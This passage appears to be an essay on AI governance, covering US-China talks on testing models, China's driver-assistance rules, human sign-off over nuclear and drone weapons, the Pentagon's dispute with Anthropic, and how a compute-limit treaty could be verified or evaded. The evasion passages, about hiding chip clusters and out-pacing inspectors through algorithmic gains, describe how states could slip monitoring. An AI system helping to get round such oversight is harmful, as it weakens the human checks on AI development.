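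On November 10, the week before Trump was due to meet Xi again in Shenzhen, Bessent said the United States and China expected to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list these subjects. Shared tests would at least give the two countries a common way to judge when a model is dangerous, which they would need before they could agree to stop there.

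Rivalry affects slower-moving governments too. The European Union presented the delay of its oversight duties partly as a way to become more competitive.

### China's own slowdowns

China has already slowed the deployment of driver-assistance AI at home. On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three university students. By Xiaomi's account, the driver-assistance system was driving at 116 km/h when it warned of an obstacle. The driver took over about a second later, but the car crashed within a few more seconds. As in the self-driving accident that killed Elaine Herzberg, a person was formally in charge but had almost no time to act.

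On April 16 China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop using customers to test unfinished driver-assistance features. They would have to test the features properly before releasing them, update cars' software less often, and get approval for remote updates. The ministry also banned the terms "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" from advertisements. Carmakers were competing fiercely at the time. Two months earlier BYD, the country's largest maker of electric cars, had announced that it would put driver assistance into nearly all its models at no extra charge.

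The slowdown did not become a permanent stop. In December 2025 the ministry approved the first two models that can take over driving under limited conditions, one in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h and the other on certain roads at up to 80 km/h. This is a staged rollout that expands where and how fast a car may drive itself, rather than how many people may use it. The limit on updates can delay good changes as well as bad ones, because carmakers also use updates to correct faults.

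So the Chinese government will restrain a fashionable technology even when its own companies are competing hard. But the rules covered every car sold in China, including Tesla's, so no Chinese carmaker lost customers at home to a foreign rival that moved faster. People could also see the harm from crashes, whereas a frontier model that might become dangerous in a year has not yet caused any harm to investigate. A government that slowed such a model would also be giving up a possible advantage over the United States.

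China's wider policy is to adopt AI quickly. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, but much of the assessment is about political content. In August 2025, the State Council set targets for the use of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government with such targets might still limit the most advanced training runs, since most of these uses do not need a frontier model.

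### Human sign-off in war

Human sign-off is hardest to preserve in war, because an enemy can exploit a delay within seconds and no regulator can make both sides wait. The United States and China have agreed on it only for decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over those decisions when they met in Lima on November 16, 2024.

Neither government gave up much by agreeing to the 2024 statement, because neither wants a software error to start a nuclear war. Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built to retaliate if an American strike killed the country's leaders, reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker. The statement is also narrow. It has no inspections, and it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the software that warns of an attack. The false alarm of 1980 began with the warning computers, and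 a president with a few minutes to respond depends heavily on such computers.

American rules for other weapons do not require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon's 2023 Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must review most such weapons before the military develops them and again before it uses them, although the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. "Appropriate" has the same weakness as the "meaningful" involvement that Green found in civilian laws, because it lets the Pentagon require less human judgment as combat gets faster. The reviews are more like Green's remedy, because officials examine the whole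 system before soldiers depend on it.

In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth told the military to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, and to aim to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time to find faults in a model that soldiers will rely on. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would not prevent such quick deployment, because it would apply only to AI research.

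A dispute with Anthropic followed within weeks. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei said such weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but today's frontier models were not reliable enough for them. When the company refused to give way in late February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

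A company can therefore insist on an autonomy limit, but its government can punish it severely for doing so. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It said the agreement preserved human responsibility for the use of force, so this supplier had limits too. The two companies disagreed about how well such terms would hold. Whichever company is right, the Pentagon is powerful enough to turn to a competitor whenever one company's limits are inconvenient, so these limits are a poor substitute for a rule that binds the military itself.

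In Ukraine, both armies have a more immediate reason to give machines more independence. Most small attack drones need a radio link to a pilot, and jamming often breaks the link just before the drone reaches its target. Engineers have responded with software that lets the drone follow a target the pilot has picked for the last few hundred metres without further instructions. Bondar (2025), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, an army needs fewer than two drones for each hit, on average, instead of five to ten. An army that gave up this advantage while its enemy kept it would lose people and ground.

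The pilot still approves the attack under this arrangement, but does so earlier and cannot cancel it once the link breaks. If a civilian walks into view in the final seconds, nobody can call the drone off. So far, jamming has therefore created more pressure to give up the chance to cancel an attack than to give up the decision to launch it. As software gets better at finding targets by itself, jamming will be a reason to hand over that decision too.

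Both armies now also keep pilots in control of many drones through a thin optical fiber that trails behind the drone and can't be jammed. The fiber adds weight, limits range and can snag on trees, but it lets the pilot see and steer until impact. Although armies adopted it because it works rather than to preserve human judgment, its use suggests that rivalry doesn't always favor the most autonomous weapon, and that engineers can make human control easier to keep by making it more reliable.

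### What a verified agreement would need

According to Lifland and colleagues, an international agreement could gain much more time than a country acting alone, perhaps even decades. To last that long, it would have to meet a version of the rate condition in which inspectors detect cheating and governments respond before the cheater can build something dangerous.

Lifland mentions two model agreements. Plan A is the AI Futures Project's own proposal. Plan S, from November 2025, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress toward superintelligent AI until people can build it safely. People could keep using existing models. The plan would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training a leading model now takes about a thousand times the upper limit.

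Inspectors can count chips, although they cannot see the calculations the chips perform. Plan S would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to be in a registered and monitored facility. If each H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to do 10²⁴ calculations. Someone could therefore hide a cluster just below the limit but would make little progress with it.

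Inspectors trying to count the world's AI chips would start at the factories. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data center. Tracing the millions of chips already sold would be harder, and would depend on sales records, power use, satellite images and spying.

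They would then have to check what the registered chips are doing. Lifland and colleagues suggest altering data centers so that the chips can only run existing models, and installing devices that monitor the traffic between machines. Governments would need these more robust checks because a state can do things a company probably would not, such as tampering with equipment inside its own buildings or corrupting it before delivery. If the two countries agreed to slow down before anyone had developed the checks, each might have to switch off most of its chips for a while to establish trust. That would be very expensive, so it makes sense to develop the equipment before an agreement.

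Finally, Plan S would ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, including work on training powerful models with fewer chips. Its proponents accept that the whole plan would have serious drawbacks. People would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections could leak secrets, and companies and investors would lose money. They also accept that the plan would create some new routes to authoritarian power, though they think the present course creates more.

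### Doubts about verification

A state could hide much more than 16 chips. A secret site with 10,000 H100s would draw about 14 megawatts, no more than a large factory, so it might not be noticeable from the air. It could exceed the limit of 10²⁴ calculations in three days. But it would need about eight years to match the 10²⁷ behind today's leading models, and inspectors would have a good chance of hearing about the site by then.

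Better algorithms would shorten those eight years. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after two years the same site could match today's leading models in under 11 months. Plan S therefore has to ban research, and inspectors would find this the hardest part of the plan to check. An algorithm can fit in a notebook, and a few dozen people can work on one without unusual equipment. Governments could interview researchers and protect informers, but a researcher in an authoritarian state takes a terrible risk by talking to a foreign inspector.

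History gives some support to both sides. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the world's largest biological weapons program. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's bases and factories, and they destroyed 2,692 missiles in under four years. People can count chips as they can count missiles, but research on algorithms is more like biology, which a few people can do in an ordinary laboratory.

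Inspections that would catch cheating might also reveal secrets. An American inspector who can confirm that a Chinese data center is not training a forbidden model may also learn how China's permitted models work, and a Chinese inspector may learn the same about American models. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan, cited by EconoTimes, suggests beginning with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, and warns that distrust between the governments could hinder even that. Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach. Lifland and colleagues explain that it would make all AI research public, so that neither side had any algorithmic secrets to protect. This would make inspection much easier, but it would also give every improvement to countries outside the agreement.

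An agreement can also fail when verification works. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's uranium so that the country would need about a year to produce enough for one bomb, which gave other countries time to respond. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was complying, but the United States withdrew in 2018. In talks on slowing AI, a Chinese negotiator would probably ask how long an American promise would last after the president who made it left office, and an American negotiator could ask who would find out if Xi changed his mind.

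If a long agreement on AI collapsed, the overhang could be enormous. Both countries might hold large stocks of chips that they had used only to run old models, and either could start training a new model on them almost at once. Lifland and colleagues therefore propose "mutually assured compute destruction", modeled on the nuclear threat that kept each superpower from attacking first. Each government would presumably have to leave its most valuable data centers open to destruction by its main rival, and trust that the rival would not destroy them by mistake.
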